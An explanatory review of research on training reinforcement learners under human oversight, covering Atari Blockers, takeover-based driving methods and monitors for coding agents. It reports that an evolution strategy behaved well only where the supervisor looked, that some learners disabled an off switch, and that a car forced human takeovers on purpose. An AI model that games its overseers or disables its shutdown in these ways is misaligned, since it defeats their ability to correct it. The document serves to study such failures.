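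Where the rule is this clear, a program can also apply it directly. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) used handwritten safety rules for four Atari games and a small road-crossing game. In Freeway, for example, a rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above the player, and the program replaces that move with a random safe one. Applying the rules requires the position of every object, which software can extract from an Atari game's memory. In the road-crossing game, a learner that received a negative reward for each collision did no better than the learners guided by rules.

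In the 2020 interview, Saunders argues for overseers because checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one. OpenAI made much the same case with the backflip. The Atari experiments are weak evidence for this argument because the catastrophes were also easy to specify.

### How learners respond when someone overrides them

Blocking can also affect what a learner learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes the environment carries out whatever action the policy selects. The modified version adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the learner's policy is π. In Pong, this function would assign probability 1 to "up" whenever the policy was about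 to move the paddle into the forbidden zone.

Whether a learner adapts to being overridden depends on what its algorithm counts as the future. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if action a is carried out in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate toward

R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over every possible next action a′. That includes actions the overseer would never allow. And when the overseer replaces an action, the algorithm credits the result to the replacement, so the blocked action never gets the blame. Q-learning therefore arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

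The proof of this requires the learner to experience every action in every state repeatedly. An overseer who always blocks a catastrophic action prevents that, so the result does not strictly cover the case where people would most want it.

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses one particular next action instead of the best one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that the policy would have chosen, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually carried out, so its estimates include the effect of future overrides, and it learns to avoid situations where overrides would reduce its reward. Evolution strategies test many variants of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward, including any that score well because they evade the overseer.

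Langlois and Everitt show the difference with a small test in which the learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In the real task, they earn 2 and 3. When the learner chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what the learner's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner loses 3 points.

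| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality | Reward for the chosen task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 |

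Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy scored highest by behaving well exactly where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see from their open attempts to exploit the flaw that something is wrong with the reward.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback, though. In one of the grid puzzles by Leike and colleagues, the learner can disable its own off switch. In another, it can drink whisky, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite. Each algorithm treats both cases alike, because in both something other than the policy decides what happens.

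A developer can change the outcome by choosing which action to record in the training data. If the data record the action that the learner proposed, an override looks like part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the part of the system that estimates future reward on the executed action. Saunders and colleagues penalise the proposed action, to teach the learner to stop proposing it. The penalty gives the learner a reason to avoid being blocked, which is harmless if safe behaviour is the only way to do so, but in Road Runner the learner had another way.

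Langlois and Everitt cite the Road Runner failure as the kind of problem their analysis could help to avoid. It might, but they did not test A3C, the algorithm the Road Runner learner used, and no choice of algorithm would have removed the extra points for dying. A learner that ignored the Blocker would still have kept trying to die, so its safety would have depended entirely on the Blocker's accuracy.

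Overrides can also do harm after they end. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to simulated drones that see only part of the surrounding traffic. The drone's policy keeps a running memory of what it has observed. While a pilot or a safety system is in control, that memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose, and the drone is more likely to collide once the policy regains control. Conrad and colleagues gave the policy information about the interruption. Their best design had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy and flew just as well when there were no interruptions.

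### Later Blockers

Researchers have tried to reduce the human labour by choosing better training data. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) collected the overseer's labels while a planning program that had learned to predict the results of its moves explored a grid world. In a puzzle set on an island, a Blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps caught every dangerous move in separate test data, while one trained on data from an ordinary learner caught 96%.

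The number of catastrophes during training is less reassuring. With the better Blocker, the learner still entered the water 22 times, compared with 100 times for the same system without a Blocker. The ordinary learner entered the water 157 times with a Blocker and 188 times without one. A Blocker can do very well on stored examples and still miss dangers when the learner reaches new situations, as also happened in Road Runner.

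A perfect Blocker would prevent every failure during training and still let the learner's final policy earn as much reward as the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves this for a filter that replaces an action only if it would take the system to a state from which it can no longer stay safe for ever. A Blocker with a deliberately low threshold does not meet this condition because it also stops harmless moves. The proof also assumes that the set of failures is given. An overseer's labels could replace that set only if the overseer recognised every failure and always knew the last moment at which it could be avoided.

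The guarantee holds only if the same filter stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter after training, because a policy trained with a filter learns to work with it and to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Developers who remove the filter to save computing time would be running the policy in conditions it was not trained in.

Saunders and colleagues also suggested calling the person back only when the learner meets something unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general this cannot work, because a learner either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the helper's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes.

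Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, build on that exception. They assume that what a learner knows about one state carries over to similar states, less reliably the more the states differ. Under this and some standard assumptions, their learner asks for help less and less often, and its average shortfall compared with the helper approaches zero. This can happen very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a state. If it takes n numbers, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving constants aside, the bound on the average shortfall per step after a million steps is 0.03 when n is 1 and 0.53 when n is 10.

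This theorem measures the shortfall against the helper, so a learner that faithfully copies a helper's bad judgement counts as a success. The Atari experiments similarly tested how well a program can stand in for a person.

Saunders and colleagues could use the game's score to define the learner's goal. Some later methods have only the interventions to learn from. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can fail, using a simulated spacecraft that is supposed to land. The overseer stops the spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground.

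How much an intervention teaches depends on how often the overseer steps in. An overseer who stops every action except the best one leaves the learner a single way to avoid interventions. An overseer who stops just one terrible action leaves a great many, most of which may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from an earlier policy, π₀, that already knows something about the task, and maximise

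E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π, π₀) ) ]

Here φ is the probability that the overseer intervenes, D measures how far the new policy's choices differ from those of the old one, and ω is the weight given to that difference. The learner changes its behaviour mainly where the overseer objects. With this method, the spacecraft landed, and the improvement was more consistent across different kinds of overseer. However, the method depends on a reasonable starting policy.

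Blockers are now also used with language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user for permission before every command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that, since August, a classifier has replaced these requests by default on several plans. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions by hand again. This is a sensible response to false alarms, but it doesn't protect against misses, which were the problem in Road Runner, where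 the Blocker failed to block.

A monitor for such agents also has to decide when to step in. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *StepSafe* that a simple safe or unsafe label marks the step that breaks a rule, although the danger may have been visible before that step and the harm may still be avoidable after it. Their training data therefore mark the first visible sign of risk, the violation, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. Before the first sign, the monitor earns one point for letting the agent continue. Between the sign and the violation, it earns one point for asking the user and half a point for stopping. At the last step that can prevent the harm, it earns points only for stopping.

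On five benchmarks, StepSafe scored 53.0 out of 100 on a measure that subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of dangers caught. The best of the other open-source monitors scored 46.2. An OpenAI language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the training labels, so the monitor learns to intervene when that model would. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a similar guard that can execute an action, ask about it or refuse it, and also identifies the labels as the difficult part, since the training itself is routine.

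*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studies human interventions in 400 sessions in which real users worked with a web agent. Some users left the agent alone, some watched it closely, some shared the work and some took over completely. Language models trained on these patterns predicted interventions 61% to 63% better than the same models without the training, and users rated the resulting agents 37% more useful. But users often intervene because they want something done differently, so a model that predicts their interventions accurately has learned their preferences as well as their sense of danger.

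## Drivers who take over when the car seems unsafe

In the Atari games, the overseer could only refuse a move, and a simple substitute replaced it. A driving instructor with a second set of controls can also take over and steer away from danger. This gives the learner evidence that the instructor objected to its driving and an example of what to do instead. Researchers have mostly tried this in driving simulators, which count crashes regardless of the instructor's judgement, so most of these experiments have an external criterion.

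### HG-DAgger and the permitted set

Imitation learning from recordings of good driving, also called behavioural cloning, often fails because small steering errors carry the car to places where good drivers never go, such as the verge. The recordings contain no examples of getting off the verge, so the next error is bigger. An older algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing examples by letting the learner drive while an expert keeps giving the action they would choose. At every step, the car carries out the expert's action with some probability and the learner's otherwise.

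In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people cannot drive well when control switches at random between them and the learner. Drivers rely on feeling the car respond, and when the learner has control, the car does not respond to them, as if the steering had a delay. They may then change how they drive, and the learner copies the distorted driving.

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, replaces the coin with the driver's judgement. The driver watches the learner, takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, steers it back to safety and returns control. Kelly and colleagues call the states that the driver judges safe the permitted set, P. A gating rule g(x) equals 0 when the state x is in P and 1 when it is not, and the car carries out

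π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

Here π_H is the human driver's choice and π_N is the choice of the learner, or novice. The driver can use the full state x, while the novice has only its sensor readings o. The software records the driver's actions during takeovers, adds them to the training data and retrains the novice.

Nobody writes P down. It exists only in the driver's decisions, so it is no longer available once the driver gets out of the car. Kelly and colleagues therefore estimate it from the novice's "doubt". The novice is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn the same task. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble their training data and to disagree in unfamiliar ones. The novice controls steering and speed, so if v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands, then

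doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

With variances of 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. The software logs the doubt each time the driver takes over. The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log, because by then the novice resembles the fully trained novice. If the log has 40 entries and the last ten average 0.05, then τ is 0.05, and the estimated permitted set is all states with doubt of at most 0.05.

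Kelly and colleagues tested the estimate in a simulation of a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. They started the trained novice from states inside and outside the estimated set. Both groups of states had similar limits on speed and direction, so that those outside the set were not absurdly dangerous.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
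| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the estimated set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Cars that started outside the set had about 12 times as many collisions and 20 times as many road departures as cars that started inside it. The simulator counted both, so the evaluation isn't circular. But it tests a threshold calculated from many takeovers, and an individual takeover could still have been a mistake. Disagreement between networks might also separate easy situations from hard ones without the driver's help, in which case the driver's takeovers just show where to set the threshold.

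Kelly and colleagues also checked the doubt threshold they had set from the takeovers. They used doubt to divide maps of 40 random road layouts into safe and unsafe areas, and compared the result with the actual positions of the road and the parked cars. The threshold was close to the best possible. They note that clear road is only roughly the same as safe road, since a car on clear road may already be unable to avoid a crash. The log is also limited because it has no entry for a danger the driver failed to notice.

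The evidence from a real vehicle is limited. Kelly and colleagues tested each method on the same five layouts, using a real car on a test area with simulated obstacles that a driver could see on a screen. In the first 5,000 samples, HG-DAgger had no collisions or road departures, DAgger had one of each, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. The reported rates imply that DAgger and behavioural cloning each covered only about a kilometre. A car that averages 0.6 collisions per kilometre would complete that distance without a collision more than half the time. Kelly and colleagues conclude only that the results suggest the method is worth testing further. They also rule it out for tasks in which an expert cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react.

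### Programs that decide when to call the driver

HG-DAgger needs a driver who watches all the time. In related methods, a program determines when the expert should take over. SafeDAgger, for example, lets the novice act only while its action is within a fixed distance of the expert's. To avoid asking the expert at every step, it trains a classifier to predict when the two actions will differ too much.

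Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, object that a single limit on the distance between the novice's and expert's actions cannot suit every situation. A small difference in steering is harmless in the middle of an empty road but can cause a crash beside a wall. Their rule lets the novice act only if its action is close to the expert's and its doubt is low. They also tested each condition alone in simulations of a pendulum and a running robot. For the same loss of safety during training, doubt alone produced a better novice than distance alone, and the combination did better still. They did not say how to choose the doubt threshold, which HG-DAgger sets using its log of takeovers.

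Doubt measures unfamiliarity, so it is a useful warning of danger only if unfamiliar places are likely to be closer to danger. Menda and colleagues explicitly assume this, on the grounds that experts keep away from danger. The assumption is reasonable for walls but less reasonable for a blind junction that the expert drives through every day, because the junction appears often in the training data and the networks' outputs will agree there.

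A more recent method fixes the boundary before training begins. In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) record an expert's runs and calculate a tube around them, the region where the expert is likely to be at each moment. The novice keeps control while it stays well inside the tube, even if it acts differently from the expert. In simulated movement tasks, control switched far less often than with older methods, and performance was similar.

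Like a written cost function, the tube does not change as the novice learns, although it still comes from the expert's behaviour. If the tube is too narrow, the method becomes behavioural cloning, and if it is too wide, training ends early, while the novice still performs poorly. The program also has to know how far into a run the novice is, which would be difficult in traffic because the timing of every trip differs.

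### Why a car may try to make people take over

A learner that copies what drivers do when they take over has no obvious reason to avoid takeovers. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, address this problem with their method, HACO. The learner receives no reward for driving and no penalty for crashing. It learns to value the human's action above the action the human overrode, and it receives a penalty when a takeover begins.

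The penalty was essential. In a run without it, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because this forced the person to take over, and human control had a high value. With nobody to take over, it left the road and never reached its destination. In another run, every takeover carried the same penalty, and the car learned to stay where it started. Pronovost and colleagues' simulated spacecraft failed in much the same way, by avoiding the ground so that nobody would stop it.

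Li and colleagues attribute the parked car to human reaction time. A person takes over slightly late, so the penalty can fall on an action with which the car was already correcting its mistake. Their solution is to make the penalty depend on how far the car's action differs from the person's:

C = 1 − cos θ

An action combines steering and acceleration, so it can be drawn as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the car's arrow and the person's. The penalty is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The penalty for a late takeover is therefore small if the car is already doing what the person would do.

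With this penalty, the car reached its destination in 83% of test trips after 30,000 steps of training, during which it crashed about 30 times. Success fell to 40% when people took over less often and drove for longer each time, though this was a single run. The trained cars also tended to drive slowly and give way often at junctions. Li and colleagues explain that people usually slow down to rescue a car, so the learner copies this slowing as well as their judgement that the car needed rescuing.

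### Proxy Value Propagation

Three of the same researchers later developed a simpler method, Proxy Value Propagation, which they presented at a conference in 2023. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, also do without reward and cost. At each step of a takeover, the software stores the person's action, a_h, and the action the novice wanted to take, a_n. A neural network then learns a value Q(s, a) for each action by making this sum as small as possible:

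(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

The sum is zero when the person's action has the value +1 and the overridden action has the value −1. Most steps have no takeover and so no label. For these, the method uses the Q-learning rule with the reward removed, which moves Q(s, a) toward γ max Q(s′, a′). The experiments use γ = 0.99. If an action leads, ten steps later, to a state where the best action is worth 1, the value of the earlier action becomes 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. In this way the labels spread back to the situations before a takeover, and the car chooses the action with the highest value.

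The value labels apply the −1 directly to the action that the novice proposed. An ordinary reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the novice's overridden ones could not do this, because reward learning needs to know which state followed an action, and the car never carried out the overridden action. Trying it out to see what happens could cause the crash that the person had prevented. The software can therefore award the +1 but not the −1, so the novice gets a point for every step in which a person drives. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the novice learned only to misbehave constantly so that people would always be in control.

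Takeovers become rarer as the novice improves. To keep the novice from forgetting what it learned from them, the software draws half of every training batch from takeover data. In CARLA, another driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73% to 33% without this step. The novice always takes the action it rates highest. When Peng and colleagues let it vary its actions at random, the car wobbled, the drivers found it hard to react in time, and the success rate fell to 20%.

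### Comparison with a fixed crash cost

Peng and colleagues compared their method with learners that received a fixed signal for crashes in the MetaDrive simulator. A car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic and obstacles. They used 50 road scenes for training and 50 different ones for testing. The simulator adds 1 to the crash count for every time step the car is in a collision, so one long scrape can count several times.

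Three of the other learners, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and Lagrangian versions of PPO and SAC (another standard algorithm), treated this count as a cost with a limit. Plain SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, had a penalty for crashes in their reward. The Proxy Value Propagation learner had only the takeovers as a safety signal.

| Learner | Training crashes | Training steps | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Crashes per test trip | Test trips completed |
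| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 76.8 | 40,000 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,840 | 1 million | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| CPO | 4,360 | 1 million | 4.4 | 1.71 | 21% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11,640 | 1 million | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |
| TD3 | 1,740 | 1 million | 1.7 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC | 2,760 | 1 million | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Human drivers | 39 | 30,000 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 97% |

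Proxy Value Propagation had one twenty-fourth as many crashes in training as SAC-Lagrangian because it learned in one twenty-fifth of the steps. The crash rates per 1,000 steps were nearly the same, but they are not quite comparable. SAC-Lagrangian's rate of 1.8 is an average over a million steps, including a long period after the learner had improved, so it may have crashed much more often at the beginning. If each crash could injure someone, the total matters more than the rate, and the total strongly favors learning from takeovers.

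After training, the advantage is less clear. TD3 had about half as many crashes per test trip as Proxy Value Propagation, although it completed fewer trips. Dividing crashes per trip by the share of trips completed gives about 0.67 for TD3 and 1.05 for Proxy Value Propagation. SAC and SAC-Lagrangian also crashed somewhat less often per trip, though the SAC-Lagrangian results varied widely between runs. By the external criterion, the fixed penalty produced a safer driver in TD3, but TD3 had more than 20 times as many crashes during training.

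The human drivers averaged 0.39 crashes per trip, fewer than any of the learners in the table. But this means the people whose judgement trained the car also crashed, at least when driving with a keyboard and a simulated view.

Crashes also varied with the control device. Training crashes fell from 76 with a keyboard to 21 with a gamepad and 12 with a steering wheel, presumably because people could rescue the car more easily. But test crashes rose from 0.90 per trip with the keyboard to 1.31 with the gamepad and 1.54 with the wheel. Peng and colleagues give no measure of spread for this comparison, so the pattern may be chance. Still, a low crash count during training can reflect good human driving and be a poor measure of what the car has learned.

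The study's design also favoured the method in some ways. The participants were five students with driving licences and video game experience, and they knew how the simulator calculated success and route completion. The learner never had access to these measures, but its teachers did, so the measures were not fully independent of the training. Participants could also take over because the car broke a traffic rule or because they would have driven differently, so a takeover was not always a judgement of danger. For each experiment, Peng and colleagues tested several saved versions of the car and reported the best one, which makes the results look better than if they had chosen a version without using the test results.

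The participants also rated the cars they had trained. The crash count provides a check on these ratings, which would be circular evidence on their own. For performance, the participants gave Proxy Value Propagation 4.8 out of 5, Intervention Weighted Regression 3.7, HACO 3.3 and HG-DAgger 2.2. The four methods ranked in the same order in the MetaDrive tests, both by trips completed and by crashes per trip. People who had trained the cars could evidently tell a good one from a bad one when the differences were this large. Their ratings would be less useful for choosing between Proxy Value Propagation and TD3, because nobody drove with TD3.

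Such comparisons also vary widely between studies. HACO completed 83% of test trips in its original paper, but 14% with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel when Peng and colleagues reran it. They think that extreme control movements, which are common with a gamepad, harm HACO because nothing limits the values it learns. That may explain why HACO failed completely with the gamepad, but it less easily explains the drop with a steering wheel, which the original drivers had also used.

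### A bound on violations of the driver's intention

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong while a person shares control of the car. Let C(s, a) be 1 if action a in state s violates the person's intention, and 0 otherwise. Let S be the expected total of these violations during training, with later ones counting for less. Then

S ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

κ (kappa) is the chance, at any step, that the novice does something the person would object to and the person fails to step in, so it measures misses by the person's own standard. ε (epsilon) is the chance that an action is undesired when the person is driving, and ψ (psi) is the share of steps in which the person drives. As before, γ is the factor that makes later steps count for less.

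The proof follows from the two ways a violation can happen. Either the novice is driving and the person misses the problem, with probability at most κ, or the person is driving and makes a mistake, with probability at most ε × ψ. Adding these bounds over all steps, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, means dividing their sum by 1 − γ.

In the MetaDrive experiment, people drove for 37% of the steps and γ was 0.99. Suppose that the person misses an undesired action in one step out of 100 and makes a mistake in two out of every 100 steps of their own driving:

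(0.01 + 0.02 × 0.37) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.0174 / 0.01 = 1.74

The weights add up to 100, so this is 1.74 violations out of a possible 100. Without the weights, the same rates allow up to 696 violations in 40,000 steps. Later in training, the person might drive for only 5% of the steps, and the bound would then fall to 1.1, of which 1.0 comes from misses. As the car improves, its safety depends more and more on whether the person notices the remaining problems, while there is little to keep them alert.

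The proof has a small gap. Peng and colleagues define the two error rates, κ and ε, for situations that arise when the person drives alone, but apply them to situations that arise when the person and the novice share the car. A good driver who rarely makes a mistake on an ordinary trip may make more when taking over from a novice that is sliding toward a lorry. The bound holds if κ and ε are the driver's error rates in the shared car, which are probably higher.

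A more basic limitation is that C records violations of the driver's intention, which need not be harmful. If the driver sees nothing wrong with passing a cyclist at 30 centimetres, that is not a violation, and the bound stays the same however many cyclists the car hits. A bound on harm would need another term in the numerator, for harmful actions that the driver finds acceptable. Takeovers contain no information about the size of that term, because the driver never takes over to prevent those actions. The crash count contains some, so the MetaDrive results are better evidence about safety than the theorem. The bound also covers only training, when the driver is in the car, and does not apply once the car drives alone.

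Peng and colleagues assume that the driver is attentive throughout training and always demonstrates the desired behaviour. If a driver does not meet this assumption, they propose defining a cost function in the training environment and using constrained optimisation to penalise bad demonstrations. Their method was designed to work without a written cost function, but this proposal would add one to check the driver.

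Combining the driver's judgement with the crash count seems sensible, since a simulator already provides the count and the driver could still cover dangers that it omits. The paper does not report a test of this combination. In the closest run, the novice also received the simulator's ordinary reward, which includes a penalty for crashes. It crashed 30 times in training and 0.77 times per test trip, both fewer than without the reward, but it completed only 76% of its trips.

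### From simulators to real roads and robots

The real car that Kelly and colleagues used in 2018 had only simulated, stationary obstacles to avoid. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used this kind of training to teach a four-wheeled delivery robot to travel along a corridor with real obstacles and moving people. Training took under 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision. They then tested each part of the task in 20 trials, counting a trial as a failure if the robot hit anything or got stuck. The robot avoided fixed obstacles in 85% of trials and moving people in 90%, and it always stopped in time when someone suddenly stepped in front of it. A robot trained by behavioural cloning managed 50%, 45% and 60% on the same tests. There were few trials, but a collision is a fixed criterion that does not depend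 on whether the supervisor would have taken over.

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined Proxy Value Propagation with an algorithm that learns a range of possible values for each action. They first tested it in MetaDrive with new road scenes, where it crashed 32 times in 50,000 training steps and Proxy Value Propagation crashed 34 times, both less than 0.7 crashes per 1,000 steps. The learners with an ordinary reward crashed at least 7,440 times in a million steps, or 7.4 times per 1,000. This difference in rates was missing from Peng and colleagues' comparison. But Li, Wang and colleagues' comparison included no Lagrangian method or CPO, so it doesn't show how takeovers compare with a cost limit.

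The new method also had 0.31 crashes per test trip, compared with 0.47 for the best reward learner, and it completed more trips. A car trained by behavioural cloning had the lowest crash rate, 0.12, but it never reached its destination. Crashes per trip can therefore be misleading without the success rate, because a car that travels only a short distance has few chances to hit something.

The same team then trained a vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University, among real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A human driver could take over at any time. The frequency of takeovers fell, rose at around 50,000 steps when the traffic became more complex, then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on.

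These are impressive results for such short training, but the team gives no count of crashes or near misses on the campus. The main measure of progress there is the takeover rate. This rate depends on the same kind of judgement that trained the vehicle, and it would also fall if the driver came to trust the vehicle.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tries to make each takeover more useful. A screen shows the car's path over the next second if it continues as it is, which makes it easier for the driver to take over before a crash becomes unavoidable. When the driver takes over, the program assumes that the same correction would also be right in the next few predicted positions, and it trains the car on all of them.

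With human drivers and 10,000 steps of training, the car completed 76% of test trips, compared with 46% for Proxy Value Propagation. Predicting four positions worked best in MetaDrive. Predicting more made the labels less accurate, because the steering that avoids a parked car now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the car's performance can fall short of the driver's, so the driver is again the standard. For the comparison that used human drivers, they report trips completed and distance covered, but not how often the car crashed in testing.

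Many of these later experiments replace the person with a program to save time. Cai and colleagues' simulated overseer follows a written safety rule, taking over when the predicted path includes a crash, leaves the road or is too slow. The delivery robot's team also ran simulations, in which the overseer was a trained driving program that crashed in about 10% of its own trips. It took over whenever it would have had less than a 5% chance of choosing the novice's action, so it was responding to differences from its own driving and not to a safety rule. Both methods are reasonable for testing how quickly a novice learns from takeovers, but neither can show whether people take over at the right moments.

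A takeover also combines a judgement of danger with a demonstration of how to escape it, and a driver may be good at the first but poor at the second. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that separates the two. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward and does not assume that what the driver does next is close to the best action. This would suit a driver who takes over at the right time but brakes too hard.

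Lin and colleagues themselves leave most takeovers to a program. Their robot arm learns five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. At intervals, a scheduling program chooses between the arm's own learned policy and two kinds of automatic help. One steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration, and the other carries out a programmed sequence of movements. The scheduler learns from the reward for completing the task, minus a small penalty for using help. It also regularly makes the arm work alone for a while, since success with help is poor evidence of what the arm can do without it.

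The human intervention rate fell to 0.77%, compared with 54% for a standard method in which a person makes every intervention, and the average success rate rose from 84% to 90%. But the scheduler's reward penalizes only failure and the use of help, not danger. A person still watches the arm and can override it for safety, so the system automates help with the task but leaves the judgement of danger to the person.

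## Cost functions learned from people's judgements

A driver who trains a car by taking over has to sit in it and pay attention for as long as training lasts. Engineers can reduce this demand by collecting a batch of judgements, fitting a cost model to them, and training the learner against that model as if it were a written cost function. The overseer can judge recordings at any convenient time, and engineers can use the same cost model to train a second robot without new judgements.

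Researchers need to know the right answer to test such a method, so in most of these experiments a script, rather than a person, generated the labels from the benchmark's own cost function. Success shows that the method can recover a known cost from limited information, but the experiments don't test whether people judge danger well.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

The overseer of an Atari game had to wait for the learner to try something dangerous, and the wait grew longer as the learner improved. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid the wait with a method called ReQueST, which uses a program to generate the dangerous behaviour.

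The method starts with recordings of earlier behaviour, from which a program learns to predict how each action changes the state. The program uses these predictions to generate imagined runs, and the user labels every move in them as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels and converts them into a reward, which is lowest for unsafe moves. The program generates new runs for the user to label until the user is satisfied with what the networks have learned. The learner then plans its actions using the predicted states and rewards. Danger therefore counts as low reward, and there is no separate cost with its own limit.

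The program chooses each imagined run τ to maximise

U(τ) + w log p(τ)

Here U measures how useful the user's answer would be, p is the run's probability under the learned predictions, and the weight w sets how realistic the run has to be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of U.

| The program looks for runs that | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| the networks disagree about | To settle uncertain cases |
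| the networks rate highly | To expose bad behaviour that they mistake for good |
| the networks rate as bad | To supply examples of danger, which are otherwise rare |
| differ from all labelled runs | To cover more kinds of behaviour |

In one experiment, a point moves around a square with a goal in the lower left corner and a trap in the upper right. It starts near the goal during training, but in the final test it starts near the trap and has to get around it. ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could collect judgements only about states that the agent had reached in training. They learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

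Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that the comparison methods would rarely come across the trap, and they set w to 0, which let ReQueST request labels for any position on the map. In a racing game with camera images, the opposite setting worked best, and ReQueST requested labels only for runs that its predictions allowed. A simulated user gave all the labels by checking, for example, whether a position lay inside the trap, so the 100% measures agreement with the rule that produced the labels.

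ReQueST also needs recordings of the agent acting before it can generate hypothetical behaviour. Reddy and colleagues made these recordings by letting the agent act at random, which they concede may lead it into real danger. They argue that many later tasks can share the same recordings, and suggest that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random ones.

### Human labellers in a 3D world

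Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested that suggestion with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The learner sees a simulated arena through its own camera and has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls and the learner can fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two red blocks determines the reward that an ordinary learner receives, so touching a block counts as tampering.

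Twenty contractors were told to explore the arenas and spent 160 hours in total steering through them. The judgements took only 10 more hours. A contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve between −1 and 1 for each clip to show how good every moment was. The first 500 curves covered random behaviour, and another 200 covered behaviour that the reward model rated as very good or very bad.

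Contractors supplied these labels, but the researchers set the standard by telling them to draw negative values near the edge or a block. Because a single contractor drew the curves in each round, the experiment does not show whether a second person would have drawn them differently.

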